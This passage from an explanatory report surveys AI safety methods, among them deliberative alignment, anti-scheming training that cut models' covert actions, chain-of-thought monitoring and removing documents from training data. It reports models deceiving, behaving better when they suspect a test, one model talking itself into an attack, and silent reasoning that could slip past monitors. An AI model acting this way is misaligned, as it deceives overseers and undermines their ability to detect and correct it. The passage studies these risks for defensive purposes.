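4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with rewards from a second model that can see the rules.

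In one example, a user used a simple cipher to disguise a request for help evading the police. OpenAI's o1 decoded the message in its reasoning, identified the policy that applied and refused. It had to recognise the case, recall the rule and act on it, three steps that a recitation test leaves out. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time on a range of safety tests. It resisted more attempts to get around its rules and refused fewer harmless requests, and the training carried over to unfamiliar situations.

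Later evidence is more mixed. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on a short set of rules against deception. They then counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
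|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions in artificial scenarios | o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions in artificial scenarios | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling real use | Not specified | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The artificial scenarios came from 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built them independently of the training, so the first two rows are good evidence that the models could apply the rules in new situations. The third row is less reassuring because the improvement was smaller, and OpenAI says it doesn't fully understand why. It also warns that it used a different method there, so the size of the reduction isn't directly comparable.

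One possible reason is that the training also made models more likely to recognise that they were being tested. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its reasoning, and fewer when they added such thoughts. So part of the improvement in the artificial scenarios may come from the models noticing the test, and that part wouldn't carry over to real use.

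The method can also leave old behaviour in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small open models on safety reasoning written by other models, and the trained models still gave some unsafe answers. For many harmful requests where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight answers the researchers collected were safe. The models could apply the rules to those requests but didn't do so every time.

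Unsafe answers tended to have hidden states closer to those of the original, untrained model. Choosing the answer whose hidden state was least like the original's cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of tests, though it also lowered the models' scores on mathematics and general knowledge. These models had up to 14 billion parameters and learned by imitating others, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's models. It still shows why testers should repeat each scenario, since a single test will usually miss the problem if the assistant reveals the clinic's name only one time in eight.

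It is uncertain how well the method handles untried combinations of rules. Some of OpenAI's rules against deception settle conflicts. One requires the model to treat any pressure to deceive as a violation of its core policy, and another requires it to assume a violation when it's unsure. General rules like these could settle a conflict between honesty and each of 49 other rules without separate training on every pair. But OpenAI measured performance in new situations, not on new pairs of rules.

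In the hospital, the method would help only if the assistant looked up the right rule. If it classified the brother's message as a request for directions, it might restate the rules about directions and then name the clinic. A model can also write down a relevant consideration and still decide against it, as the AI judges in *Cherry-pick Override* did.

### Teaching reasons as well as rules

The reason for a rule can extend to cases the rule's author didn't think of. For example, a privacy rule that mentions "records" might not seem to apply to the name of a patient's clinic, but an assistant that had also learned that patients should control who finds out about their health would have a reason to withhold it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies heavily on this idea. It explains the purpose behind most of the behaviour it calls for and keeps only a short list of absolute prohibitions.

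Anthropic's experiments with such documents, described earlier, suggest that explanations can affect how a model generalises from examples, and an untried combination of rules requires it to generalise. But the model still has to connect the reason with the case. Understanding why diagnoses are private won't help an assistant that doesn't notice that the clinic's name reveals one. Reasons also leave more room for bad arguments. Mythos 5 persuaded itself that the person it was attacking wasn't real, and an assistant might do the same with the idea that a brother who offers a lift must already know the diagnosis. In the replays of that incident, an explicit ban stopped most of the attacks after clarifications about the facts had failed, so it may be worth stating the most important rules outright even when the model also knows the reasons for them.

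The developer could compare the approaches by training three copies of the same assistant. One would learn the 50 rules from examples, the second would also practise restating them, and the third would also learn the reasons for them. None would see situations involving the pairs of rules the developer had set aside. If the third copy disclosed less than the others on those pairs, the explanations would have helped with combinations it had not been taught. The testers would also need to check how often each copy suspected it was being tested, since a difference between the copies could explain the result.

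### The opposite argument: safe because it cannot combine facts silently

A developer could also use the failures reported in this literature to argue that a model is safe. If a model can't combine even two facts without writing out the steps, it can't plan anything complicated in secret, and people or other models can read its plans as it writes them.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for this kind of oversight. Its 41 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, describe readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They argue in part that a model must use its written reasoning as working memory when a task is hard enough. They recommend that developers avoid training methods that would make the reasoning less informative.

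*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish in a safety case of this kind. The developer must show that the model's reasoning remains readable, find out which dangerous things the model can do without written reasoning, and show that these aren't enough to cause a catastrophe.

Failed two-hop questions are poor evidence for that second point, since some failures, like those on the invented couples, may be artefacts of the test. Clymer and colleagues set a much higher standard for claims of inability, under which the developer should train the model to do the task and show that it still fails. A single failure under one wording, by a model without that training, is far from meeting the standard, because even meaningless filler in the prompt can raise a model's score.

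Results from 2026 weaken the argument further. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could do tasks that take a human roughly three minutes without writing out its reasoning. They suggested that this might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but was probably too little for complex long-term planning. They thought the 25 minutes they projected for 2030 would allow much more subversion. GPT-6 Astra may already have reached that level. Ward and colleagues also regard their measurements as a lower bound, because better prompts might improve the models' results.

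Deciding whether to name a clinic is a short task, so the hospital couldn't count on seeing that decision in the assistant's written reasoning. Monitoring is more promising for long tasks. Ward and colleagues note that the length of software tasks that models can complete with written reasoning has doubled about every six months, compared with about every year for tasks without it. If those rates hold, models' most demanding tasks will continue to depend on written reasoning.

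Developers may also be able to make that reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model to do this improved monitoring in several settings, including for models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. The improvement matters most when a model leaves relevant information out of its reasoning, because a better monitor can't recover that information. We don't yet know whether the improvement lasts through further training, particularly as models do more without writing anything down.

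A developer can therefore no longer rely on a general claim that language models can't reason silently. It would have to measure how much silent reasoning each new model can do and show that this is far less than a catastrophe would require. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is a version of this argument for particular models, with a coverage date of 15 July 2026. Astra is another company's model, so its results don't refute the claim, but they show how quickly such a claim can go out of date.

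### Removing documents from training

A developer might also try to make a model safe by removing documents about a dangerous subject from its training text, so that the model never learns the key facts and has nothing to combine. But the remaining documents may still imply those facts.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could work out a fact from hints scattered across their training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on statements giving the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, without written reasoning or any of the distances in its prompt. In other experiments, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on input-output pairs could define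 the function that produced them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complex patterns.

This success came on a different kind of task from the failure on invented couples. Each distance was a separate clue to the same hidden fact, so training could gradually strengthen one conclusion. The facts about a couple formed a chain, and the model had to use one to look up the other while answering. The model also already knew Paris well, just as it knew the real programming language in the half-invented pairs that models could sometimes combine.

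Stronger latent reasoning makes removing documents less dependable, because the model can infer a missing fact through more steps. Written reasoning makes it less dependable still, because a model that can't combine the remaining clues internally may be able to do so when it writes out its steps. Testers should therefore let the model reason at length in writing when they check whether the removal worked.

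The hospital would face the same problem if it fine-tuned its assistant on patient files after deleting every diagnosis. Prescriptions, clinic names and appointment dates would remain, and together they would often be enough to infer the diagnosis. Deletion better protects information that the remaining text doesn't imply, such as a randomly assigned record number.
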